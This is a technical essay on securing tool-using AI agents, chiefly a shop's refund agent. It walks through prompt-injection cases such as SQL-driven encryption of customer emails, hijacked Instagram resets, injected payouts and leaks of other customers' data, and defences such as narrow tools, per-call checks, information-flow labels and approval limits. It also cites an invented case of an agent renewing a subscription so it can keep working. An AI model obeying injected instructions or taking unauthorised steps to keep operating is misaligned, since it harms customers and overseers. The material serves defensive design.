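A web address can point almost anywhere, and a shell command or database query can do almost anything. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Sean Park of TrendAI describes a support agent with a tool that runs SQL, the standard language for reading and changing databases. In one scenario, a support ticket makes the agent replace every customer's email address with an encrypted version that only the attacker can decrypt. The database's own functions do the encryption, so the attacker installs no malware.

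Limiting the agent's database account helps less than a designer might expect because, as Park points out, ordinary database roles control which tables an account can use, but not which rows. An account that can read one customer's orders can therefore read every customer's. Some databases can restrict rows too, but only if the customer is identified for each query, and a login shared by all tickets doesn't identify the customer.

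A read-only setting can also fail. A tool server for the PostgreSQL database was advertised as read-only, but its Docker image, which users had downloaded over 100,000 times, still contained a bypass that researchers had disclosed more than a year earlier. The flaw mattered little when a person had to type an odd sequence of SQL to trigger it, but an agent may run whatever SQL a ticket describes. The narrow get_order tool has no argument that accepts SQL, so an attacker can't send the sequence through it.

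### Letting the runtime fill in identity and destination

Vercel gives the example of an analytics tool that takes a client's ID, a start time and an end time. If the model supplies the ID, an attacker can read any client's figures. Vercel recommends having the runtime create a version of the tool with the ID already filled in, so the model chooses only the times.

When a ticket arrives, the login system identifies the customer who opened it, and the shop's runtime can limit that ticket's tools to that customer. Since reply_to_customer has no address argument, the model cannot supply a hostile address that a later check would have to catch. The model still writes the message, but its context no longer contains other customers' orders that it could reveal.

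Meta's support assistant for Instagram shows the risk of letting a conversation determine where password reset codes are sent. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing account during a password reset, so an attacker could ask it to link a victim's account to the attacker's own address. Meta told the state of Maine that hackers had likely hijacked 20,225 accounts, and blamed a bug, according to Roth (2026) in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's AI chatbot*. A reset tool that sends codes only to the address already on file would not have let the attacker supply a new one.

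### References in place of raw values

The model still has to identify the order or item it means. The runtime can give this customer's purchases labels such as item_1 and item_2, and keep a table that maps each label to the real record until the ticket closes. If a hostile model supplies somebody else's order number, the lookup fails because the number isn't in the table. If it supplies the wrong label, it gets something else that this customer bought. The runtime reads the price from the record, so the model can't inflate the refund.

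References also keep private values out of the model's context. A tool that mails replacement parts can take item_1 as an argument and send the part to the address on file without giving the model the address.

In an invented case in OpenAI's guide, an agent that pays invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and amount may be within the company's limits, but renewal is a new legal commitment that nobody authorised. References could also help here. If the payment tool accepted only a reference to an invoice that a person had approved, the agent would have no reference for the renewal.

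### Credentials and the user's own rights

The runtime can keep passwords and keys out of the model's context by attaching credentials after the model proposes a call, or by leaving this to a separate credential broker. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that work only for the current task and resource, so a stolen one soon stops working.

When the customer already has the right to do something, the tool can run with the customer's own permissions. For example, get_order could use the customer's login session to fetch the order from the shop's website. The website would then block access to other people's orders even if the runtime's code had a bug. This doesn't work for refund_item, which needs the shop's payment key.

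User-scoped rights protect the shop from its customers, but an outsider can still attack a user through the assistant. If an assistant reads an employee's mailbox with the employee's own rights, a hostile email can cause it to leak every message there to the attacker. To prevent this, the designer also has to restrict where the assistant can send data.

### Working out the worst loss

Suppose the shop keeps the original issue_refund and adds a ceiling of $100 per refund and a limit of 30 refunds an hour. If staff take 8 hours to notice an attack and stop it, the worst case is

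$100 × 30 × 8 = $24,000.

Software can enforce the ceiling and the hourly limit, but the 8 hours is an estimate of how staff will behave. An attack that begins on a Friday evening might run for 60 hours and cost $180,000. A daily cap on refunds would replace that estimate with a limit that software can enforce. The hourly limit also has to apply to the whole shop. If each conversation had its own hourly limit of 30 refunds, an attacker with ten conversations open could take $240,000 in 8 hours.

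Now suppose the runtime binds refunds to the ticket's customer, whose only refundable order cost $80. The worst-case loss on that ticket is $80, no matter how many calls the model proposes or how slowly staff react. The runtime has to record each refund before it checks the next, or two simultaneous calls could both succeed.

The $80 bound holds only if an attacker can't open tickets from other people's accounts. If the shop identifies customers by the sender's email address, an attacker could impersonate 300 customers with an $80 order each, and the shop would again lose $24,000. The money would go back to the real buyers' cards, so the attacker would gain little, but that might not deter a vandal or a competitor. An attacker using his own accounts has to buy $80 of goods for every $80 refund and profits only by keeping the goods.

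The shop can keep the hourly limit as well as the binding. With both, an 8-hour attack could reach at most 240 refunds, or $19,200 if every order cost $80. But an attacker can use up the allowance on purpose and leave honest customers waiting.

### Two tests for dangerous combinations

Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The third condition is easy to meet without noticing, because any web request or clickable link can carry data out, as the image did in EchoLeak. A single product can meet all three conditions, as GitHub's MCP server did when it could read public issues written by anyone, read private code and create pull requests that exposed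 that code. Willison worries most about people who combine tools from different suppliers, because no supplier can protect them from the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stolen data to harmful actions. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
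- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta gives three ways to change an email assistant that has all three. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data or sensitive systems, or send messages only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

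The table applies both tests to the refund agent, to two variations on it, and to a separate overnight job.

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Worst result with a compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six original tools | all three conditions | A, B and C | the shop's takings and every customer's data |
| Only read_ticket and update_payout_account | no external communication | A, B and C | the shop's takings |
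| Narrowed tools | private data and untrusted content, but replies go only to this customer | A, B and C | an $80 refund, in the example above |
| Overnight job that refunds cancelled orders and reads no outside text | no untrusted content | B and C | whatever its refund tool permits |

The agent with only two tools passes the trifecta test but could still lose all the shop's takings. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes the Rule of Two because it also covers actions that change state.

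Taken literally, the Rule of Two requires supervision of that agent with either the original tools or the narrowed ones, although the possible losses are very different. Even an $80 refund that the shop's records support would need supervision. A designer could argue that binding the customer, the amount and the card is itself a reliable means of validation, but Meta doesn't say how reliable the validation must be. The maximum possible loss is therefore a better guide to whether a person should approve each refund.

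Willison also objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", since an agent with both could do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters, so an agent without B could change only unimportant things, such as files in a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". The rule holds up better under this reading, but a team can still misapply it by failing to recognise that a system is sensitive.

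The overnight job passes both the trifecta test and the Rule of Two because it reads no outside text. But a backdoor in the model's weights could still make it refund the wrong orders. A designer who assumes the model is compromised, whatever the cause, should therefore count untrusted input as always present. Any agent with private data and a way to send it to an outsider then fails the trifecta test. The Rule of Two requires supervision for any agent that can access sensitive systems or private data and can also change state or communicate externally.

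### Showing risky tools only when the task needs them

The shop can choose its tools once, but a general-purpose agent's needs change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue on GitLab, a site for sharing code, and then to summarise it. The agent needs write access to one comment box for the first request and no write access for the second. Clearing the context between requests would be secure, but the agent would forget its earlier work. If it keeps the context, any hostile text from the first request is still there when the permissions change.

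Iyer and Suresh Babu propose a method called Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which chooses the visible tools again at every step:

1. A developer writes a contract for each tool, listing the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its risk level. A risky tool also lists the authorisation facts that must be true before the agent can see it. For send_email, that fact is that someone or something trusted has confirmed the recipient.
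2. Software searches for the best sequence of tools from the current facts to the user's goal. Each sequence scores one point per tool, plus a penalty λ multiplied by the total risk of its tools, and the lowest score wins. Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4.
3. The software shows the agent the next tool in that sequence, unless the tool is risky and its authorisation facts are missing.
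4. In that case, it shows a trusted tool that can establish a missing fact, such as a request for the user's confirmation. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for help.

With λ = 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, while a sequence of four low-risk steps scores 4, so the software selects the longer, safer route.

The main test had 182 tasks and a library of 100 simulated tools. It paired 80 of the tasks with three differently worded injections each, all meant to trigger a risky tool, for a total of 240 attack trials. The agent in these trials was a simple program that always followed an injection if the risky tool was visible.

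| How the software chose the visible tools | Average number of risky tools visible per step | Trials in which the agent called the attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Tools that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next tool on the shortest route, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, with λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

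All five approaches completed every task. Keyword filtering cut the visible risky tools by about 90% but didn't stop a single attack, which should concern teams that already filter tools to save money. Filtering by relevance keeps the tools that sound useful for the task, and an attacker can choose one of those.

The 0% follows almost automatically from the design, because an agent can't call a tool that the runtime doesn't offer. The 25% also comes from how the test was built, since 20 of the 80 tasks contained a tempting shortcut through a risky tool. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro, gave the same 25% and 0% when they replaced the simple program.

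The method let through 25% of attacks when injected text could set the authorisation facts, the same as the version that ignored risk. When λ was 0.5, the penalty was too small to stop the search from choosing the risky shortcut, which the software then refused to show. As a result, the agent failed half of the tasks that required a risky tool, and overall completion fell to 89%. With real models, the method used about 17% more tokens than the version that ignored risk.

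Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks, attacks and risk labels themselves, and they haven't yet tested the method on an independent benchmark. They give each tool one risk level, which doesn't account for tools that are dangerous only in combination. They also say the method doesn't stop an attacker from supplying bad arguments once a tool is visible. This matters a lot for the refund agent, because nearly every ticket needs the refund tool and the gate would usually be open. The shop would benefit more from narrowing the tool's arguments, while gating suits an assistant that has 100 tools and needs only a few for each task.

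### What a narrow interface costs

One SQL tool could answer any question about the shop's orders. With narrow tools, a developer has to write, test and maintain a function for each new kind of question.

Some legitimate requests will fail. A customer may have closed the card they paid with, or may have received the kettle as a gift and have no order in their own account. The narrowed tools can't handle either case, so the agent has to pass the ticket to staff. If 3% of 1,000 monthly claims are like this, staff handle 30 extra tickets a month, which is worth it to prevent a $24,000 loss. But if a third of claims need an exception, the shop would do better to build a narrow tool for the most common kind.

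The greater danger is that someone restores the general tool. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed alternatives. A developer facing a weekend backlog might add a run_sql tool as a temporary fix, which would again put every customer's data at risk, however narrow the other tools were. The shop can reduce this pressure by logging the tasks the agent couldn't complete and telling staff which limit blocked each one. If analysts need to ask free-form questions, they can have a separate agent that reads no tickets and queries a copy of the data with customers' personal details removed.

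Some agents need a general tool. A coding agent has to run programs that its designer didn't anticipate, and a list of approved commands gives little protection if one of them runs code the agent has just written. The designer therefore has to get most of the protection from the environment in which the commands run.

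## Authorising each tool call outside the model

An isolated environment can contain a shell command, but a refund moves real money wherever the code runs. For tools such as issue_refund, much of the protection has to come from checking each call before the tool runs. Capability gating only controls whether the agent may use issue_refund, and the shop has to allow that for customers to get refunds. The gate then allows a $39 refund to the card that paid for order 4417, but also a $900 refund to a bank account named in a ticket.

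The narrowed refund_item tool avoids part of this problem because the model no longer chooses the amount or the destination. But a shop that gives partial refunds, or refunds customers whose cards have expired, may need to restore those arguments. It then needs per-call authorisation to check whether the values in each proposed call are acceptable.

### What three frameworks check by default

In his June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic found that LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit lack per-call authorisation by default. The table shows what each does instead and includes LangChain's companion, LangGraph.

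| Product | Default limits | What happens to the argument values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | the developer's list of tools; usually a check of the input's shape | the tool receives them unless the developer has added a check |
| LlamaIndex | the developer's list of tools; a description of the input's shape | the tool receives them; a person sees them first only if the tool's author has written that step |
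| Stripe Agent Toolkit | a list of permitted actions; the permissions of a restricted Stripe key | the toolkit forwards the model's choice of amount, currency, customer and redirect address |

LangChain's callbacks are functions that run at certain moments, for example to write a log entry when a tool starts. A callback's return value can't reliably stop the tool call, though developers could easily mistake callbacks for a safeguard. Stripe's restricted keys give protection because they can rule out whole kinds of action, but a key that allows a $39 refund also allows a $900 one.

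Mellafe Zuvic presents these findings as hardening advice and doesn't claim that any of the products is vulnerable, since each leaves this check to the developer. He didn't examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have its own checks.

LangChain doesn't appear to have replied publicly, and its main way of intercepting calls is older than the audit. A February 2026 listing of its source code by Supermodel Tools already includes wrap_tool_call, which lets developers wrap their own code around every tool call. Arcjet, which sells checks for such calls, correctly points out in *Which runtime security tools integrate with LangChain or AutoGPT?* that the developer still has to write the rule that allows or denies the call. There are also free add-ons, including one described on PyPI's *langchain-tool-guard* page that can restrict fetch_url to approved domains, though its developers warn of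 known ways around it.

LlamaIndex and Stripe may have changed their defaults since June. A team using any of the three can test the current behaviour by sending a forbidden value through the normal dispatch to a fake backend and checking whether the fake account changes.

### ScopeGate's checks in order

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, which applies the operator's policy to each call without using a language model. When a ticket opens, the refund agent's runtime could add the customer's details from the shop's records to that policy. Suppose the policy for the kettle ticket allows refunds only on order 4417, only to the original card, and only up to $100. ScopeGate would then handle two proposed calls as follows.

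| Check | $39 on order 4417 to the original card | $39 on order 4417 to an account named in the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: does the policy list this tool? | yes | yes |
| Allowed values: are the order and the destination on their lists? | yes | the destination isn't, so ScopeGate refuses |
| Money ceiling: is the amount a finite number from 0 to 100? | yes | not reached |
| Idempotency key: has the runtime supplied one? | yes | not reached |
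| Default deny: has the call passed every check? | yes, so the refund runs | no, so the tool never runs |

Default deny also covers errors. If ScopeGate itself fails while it is examining a strange argument, it refuses the call.

An idempotency key is a unique label on a payment request that lets the payment provider recognise a repeated request and make the payment only once. ScopeGate checks only that the runtime has supplied a key, so the shop has to ensure that repeated refunds get the same key. If the runtime makes a new key for every proposed call, the provider will treat a second refund on the kettle as a new payment. A key made from the order and item numbers would let the provider recognise the duplicate.

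ScopeGate's basic design checks each argument against its own limit and doesn't relate one argument to another, so a $100 ceiling allows a $90 refund on a $39 kettle. If the same customer had also bought a $300 oven and the shop raised the ceiling to $300, the model could claim $300 for the kettle. The shop would also need a rule that caps each refund at what the customer paid for that item, minus what the shop has already refunded for it, and looks up both amounts at the time of the call.

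### How well ScopeGate did in tests

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 prepared calls that ScopeGate should refuse, and it allowed none of them. Some of the calls disguised a forbidden value with invisible characters or lookalike letters from another alphabet. Others changed the type of an argument, misspelt a tool's name, left out the idempotency key or used odd amounts.

These tests had exposed a mistake in an earlier version. Many programming languages have a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which can result from an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. NaN is neither greater than nor less than 100, or any other number. The earlier version refused amounts above the ceiling, so an amount of NaN passed. The current version allows an amount only if it is a finite number within the range, which excludes NaN. Other teams can make the same mistake whenever they write a check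 as a list of things to refuse.

In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds, and ScopeGate gave it a reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised attempts. Nine other outputs were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed.

Mellafe Zuvic also tested ScopeGate with GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-air, two models that had attempted the attacker's action in every injection trial of his 27-model sweep. Each model proposed an unauthorised payout in all 10 of its trials, and ScopeGate blocked every payout.

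One person built ScopeGate, wrote the attacks and ran the tests, so the results need independent confirmation. ScopeGate gives the same answer to the same call every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a refused call. The danger is a kind of call that the tests didn't cover. Mellafe Zuvic lists several that he left for later, including DNS rebinding, in which an approved domain name starts pointing to a different machine after the check.

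The evidence on false refusals is weaker. ScopeGate allowed all 10 harmless calls in one test, but with so few trials the true false-refusal rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). A shop could learn more by running the check on a month of past refunds and counting how many legitimate ones it would have blocked.

### Why the model must not supply the rules

Mellafe Zuvic's rule is that no part of the policy may come from a model's output. Without it, a hostile ticket that makes the model propose a $900 refund could also make it raise the refund limit to $900, and the check would pass.

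The danger is less obvious when a model helps write the policy before the agent starts. If an analyst asks a model to read last year's tickets and suggest a refund ceiling, hostile text in those tickets could influence the number. A person might notice a ceiling of $9,000 but miss one of $150. The ceiling should come from the shop's refund terms, and the list of accounts from its payment records. The rule may still use facts that change during a conversation, such as how much the shop has already refunded, as long as the model can't write to them.

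The shop can write such a policy once, but nobody can write rules in advance for every request to a personal assistant. For example, sending an email is appropriate if the user asked the assistant to send Alice an update, but suspicious if the user asked for a summary of unread mail. Several research systems therefore have a language model write the rules for each request and use ordinary code to enforce them.

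### Rules written for each request

| System | Who writes the rules | What a rule-writing model reads | How the rules can become looser during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | the operator | no model takes part | they can't |
| Conseca | a model | the request, tool documentation and context the developer trusts | they can't, though the agent can ask the user to confirm a blocked action |
| Progent | a model, within any fixed rules people have added | the request at first, then also tool results | an approver, which may be a person or an automatic setting, accepts the change |
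| ToolFence | a model, together with the operator's rules | the request and reviewed tool schemas | the operator's software or a second model approves a new permission |

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a prototype built at Google. A model writes a policy that limits what the agent can do. That model isn't shown incoming emails or other tool results, because they could contain injected instructions. In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice, only to her company's addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject, and it forbids deleting anything. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English so that a person can review it.

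In a small test with 20 tasks, the agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. It completed about as many as with Conseca, 12.2, under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under a policy that blocked every change.

Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This was a single attack, so it is weak evidence of how Conseca would perform against a determined attacker.

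The exception shows a limit of the design. If a user asks the agent to do what the manager's email requests, the policy writer can't determine which actions the request will require, because it isn't allowed to read the email.

Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deals with such requests by updating the policy as the agent learns more. Suppose Alice's email asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack, a workplace chat service. After the agent reads it, a model proposes adding permission to read mail and post to Slack. Ordinary software then compares the old and new policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

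*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. The software checks this with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether any argument values would break the rule. An update that restricts Slack messages to one recipient passes the check, but one that adds permission to email the inbox to a stranger fails and needs approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

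Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. But Shi and colleagues ran these tests with an approver that accepted every policy change, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the results, which mostly measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies under attack. The first policy, which GPT-4o wrote before seeing any hostile text, alone cut the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%.

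*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own policy. The warning seems to concern an earlier version without the solver. In the current version, hostile text can still produce a request to loosen the policy, and protection then depends on whoever approves or rejects that request.

### How ToolFence ties arguments to their sources

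The ToolFence system of Li and colleagues is more specific about where each argument may come from. It works as follows.

1. A language model reads the user's request and a set of tool schemas that the operator has reviewed. It turns the request into permissions, each of which names a tool and usually limits how often the agent may use it.
2. Each permission has a rule for every argument. The value may have to match one in the request or in a trusted record, or it may have to come from a particular field in a particular tool's output. The agent may choose freely only where the value isn't sensitive.
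3. Ordinary code checks each proposed call against the permissions and reserves one use before the tool runs. Two simultaneous calls therefore can't both use a permission for one payment.
4. If no permission covers a call, a second language model judges whether the user's request requires it. If that model approves, the code adds a limited permission and the agent has to propose the call again.

For the $100 bill payment described earlier, the permission requires the account to come from the bill, so the account in the injected message fails the check. Tool results can supply values for an existing permission but can't create a new one.

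Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with several models on four benchmarks. The table gives the results for Qwen3-max. An attack counts as successful if the attacker's action ran in the simulated environment.

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Successful attacks, without and with ToolFence | Harmless tasks completed, without and with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | hostile text in tool results | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
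| ASB | hostile text in tool results or memory | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox | hostile tool descriptions | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | attacks spread over many steps | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in all 15 combinations of benchmark and model. CaMeL also reached a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, but it completed only 43.1% of harmless tasks. It took 12.95 times as long as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.63 times for ToolFence.

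The argument rules account for much of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed them in a test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. The second model mainly helped the agent finish its work. Removing it cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, but hardly changed the attack success rate.

The AgentLAB result shows how an attacker can get round the design by spreading instructions over several records. A harmful step can then look like a necessary part of the task, and the second model may approve too broad a permission. The attacker can also choose the arguments in the call that the second model reviews. None of these tests used attacks adapted to ToolFence, so the 0% result on AgentDojo doesn't rule out a successful attack.

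A separate test shows why ToolFence would be a poor main control for the refund agent. Its strictest setting let through five of 285 unauthorised calls, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". The check passed because the account came from the request. A hostile customer could likewise ask the shop to send $900 to a "new account". Conseca and Progent also trust the user's request and would have the same problem.

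These systems suit an assistant that works for an employee. The company can set outer limits by hand and let a model write narrower rules within them for each request. If the model can only remove permissions, the agent stays within the fixed limits even if a rule is corrupted. Progent supports fixed rules, but it checks any call they don't mention against the model's rules. A company using Progent would therefore have to explicitly forbid changes to its payout account, since leaving the tool that makes them off the permitted list wouldn't be enough.

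### When to ask a person

When the rules don't clearly settle a call, the runtime can ask a person. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that can allow a call, deny it or prompt for confirmation. It applies its hard prohibitions first, so a person never sees a forbidden call and can't approve it by mistake. But if no rule matches a call to a known tool, the runtime allows it unless the tool's own settings require confirmation. A developer who adds a payment tool and forgets that setting could let the model use it freely.

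In the shop, a request to change the payout account should never reach a person, and a $39 refund that matches the records can run automatically. Staff should see claims that the records can't settle, such as those involving a closed card or a gift.

The approval screen should show the exact call, including the full destination account, beside the facts from the shop's records. It should leave out the model's argument for the refund. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic takes this precaution even with an automatic reviewer, removing the coding agent's own messages from what the reviewing model reads so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

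An approval should cover one use of the exact values approved. If the model changes the account or the amount afterwards, the runtime has to ask again.

### How carefully people check

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval, which suggests that they think harder about a whole plan than about one more command.

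In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so staff who handle a shop's real money may be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to send staff only a few requests.

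Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop prompting them about shell commands.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now let a model answer many of these requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that can review requests from Codex, the company's coding agent, to leave its sandbox. OpenAI reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests in a sample of internal traffic from March 2026. That figure describes a model's decisions, so it can't be compared with the rates at which Claude Code's users approve prompts.

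In Anthropic's tests, its reviewer missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it.

In a later test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the reviewer on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with it off, so the test is little evidence of how much the reviewer helps. A reviewing model is most useful for a coding agent, where nobody can list every proper command in advance. For most refunds, the shop's records already show whether the refund is due, so a model's opinion would add little.

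### Limiting repeated requests

A compromised model can keep rewording a request that staff have refused. If a careful employee wrongly approves 5% of bad requests, and each decision is independent, an attacker who makes 20 requests has a 64% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.95²⁰). A cap of three requests per ticket reduces this to 14%. At the cap, the runtime should stop the agent and have a person deal with the customer directly.

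Claude Code has a related limit, which makes it stop and turn to the user after its reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Because it counts only blocked actions, it doesn't restrict how many approval requests a person receives. The shop needs to count approval requests across all of a customer's tickets, so that opening a new ticket doesn't reset the total.

A cap on requests does little good if staff approve nearly everything. If they approve requests as readily as Anthropic's testers, an attacker would probably succeed on the first try. The shop should therefore also limit what staff can approve through the agent. If it allows at most five exceptions a day, each for no more than $100, it can lose at most $500 a day even when staff approve every request without reading it.

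## Limiting where untrusted data can go

A cap on refunds limits how much money the shop can lose, but an agent can still leak data in emails that pass every check. Suppose the shop uses the original get_order and send_email tools and allows emails only to the customer who opened the ticket. A customer, Ana, writes a ticket that makes the model look up Ben's order and email her his home address. The email is allowed because Ana opened the ticket. To catch the leak, a check would have to detect another customer's address in ordinary prose, even if the model had translated it or spelt it backwards.

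The narrowed get_order tool avoids this leak because it returns only Ana's own orders. But some agents need broader access. A manager's assistant may need every customer's records, and a support agent may need internal notes that customers shouldn't see. In these cases, the runtime can use information-flow control, which means recording where each piece of data came from and using that record to decide where it may go.

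### Labels and taint

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of information-flow control developed at Microsoft for AI agents. Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source. Tools attach these labels to their results and can label each field separately. For example, a tool that returns an order can label the price as trusted and the delivery note as untrusted.

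Text that draws on two sources takes the stricter label of each kind. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, the people who may read text made from *x* and *y* are

*R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

Taint spreads when text from two sources is combined, because the result is untrusted if either source is. A model's output could draw on anything in its context, so the runtime gives the output the combined label of the whole context.

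Before each call, the runtime applies two rules. Under the confidentiality rule, data may go only to people allowed to read it. Under the integrity rule, a call with serious consequences may run only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of call or its arguments. The table follows the labels through Ana's attack.

| Step | Integrity of the data | Who may read the data | Who may read the whole context afterwards |
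|---|---|---|---|
| 1. read_ticket returns Ana's message | untrusted | Ana, the shop | Ana, the shop |
| 2. get_order returns Ben's order | price trusted, delivery note untrusted | Ben, the shop | the shop |
| 3. The model proposes an email to Ana | untrusted | the shop | no change, because the runtime blocks the call |

If the model had looked up Ana's order instead, she would still have been an allowed reader after step 2, and the confidentiality rule would have let the email through. The rule doesn't inspect the email's wording, so disguising Ben's address doesn't get around it. The rule also blocks harmless messages. Once Ben's order is in the context, the agent can't tell Ana that it is looking into her problem.

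The integrity rule causes more trouble because it would block every refund and reply. Even an honest ticket is untrusted text, and the model reads it before proposing anything. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's own messages are trusted, but a shop can't trust its customers' messages, so it has to keep the ticket from influencing which calls the agent makes.

### Plans fixed in advance

An agent can choose its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The assistant commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

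This pattern is one of six in the paper. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern limits what the agent can do in return for protection.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | a hostile request can lead to the wrong action on the list |
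| Plan-then-execute | the model lists its calls before it reads untrusted text | change arguments, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | make the answer about that document wrong |
| Dual LLM | one model plans, and another model without tools reads untrusted text | corrupt values that the planner passes on without seeing |
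| Code-then-execute | the model writes a program that calls tools and other models | change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | the runtime removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | influence the action chosen before the removal |

The paper suggests the action selector and context minimisation for a customer service chatbot. The refund agent's model could choose between actions such as "refund an item" and "pass to staff". The runtime would then remove the ticket from the context before the model wrote the reply, so Ana's text couldn't dictate the wording. But the reply couldn't answer anything else she had asked.

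Plan-then-execute doesn't protect against a hostile request. The ticket is the request here, so a shop using the pattern would need its developers to write the plan themselves. For most tickets, it would be enough for the agent to read the ticket, look up the order, refund the item if the records allow it, and reply.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the agent's work between two models. A privileged model has access to the tools but reads only trusted input, mainly the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores their results in variables.

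If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as $VAR1. The quarantined model summarises it, and the controller stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to display $VAR2. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so instructions in the email never reach it. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can verify the answer, for instance by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

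Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a flaw in the design itself, which Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to whatever address is in the variable. The refund agent would have the same problem if it took a bank account number from a ticket this way.

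### FIDES: labels on hidden values

Costa and colleagues' planner, FIDES, adds labels to the two-model pattern. It puts a result in a variable only when showing the result to the planning model would make the context's label stricter. The model can therefore see an order's price but not the delivery note.

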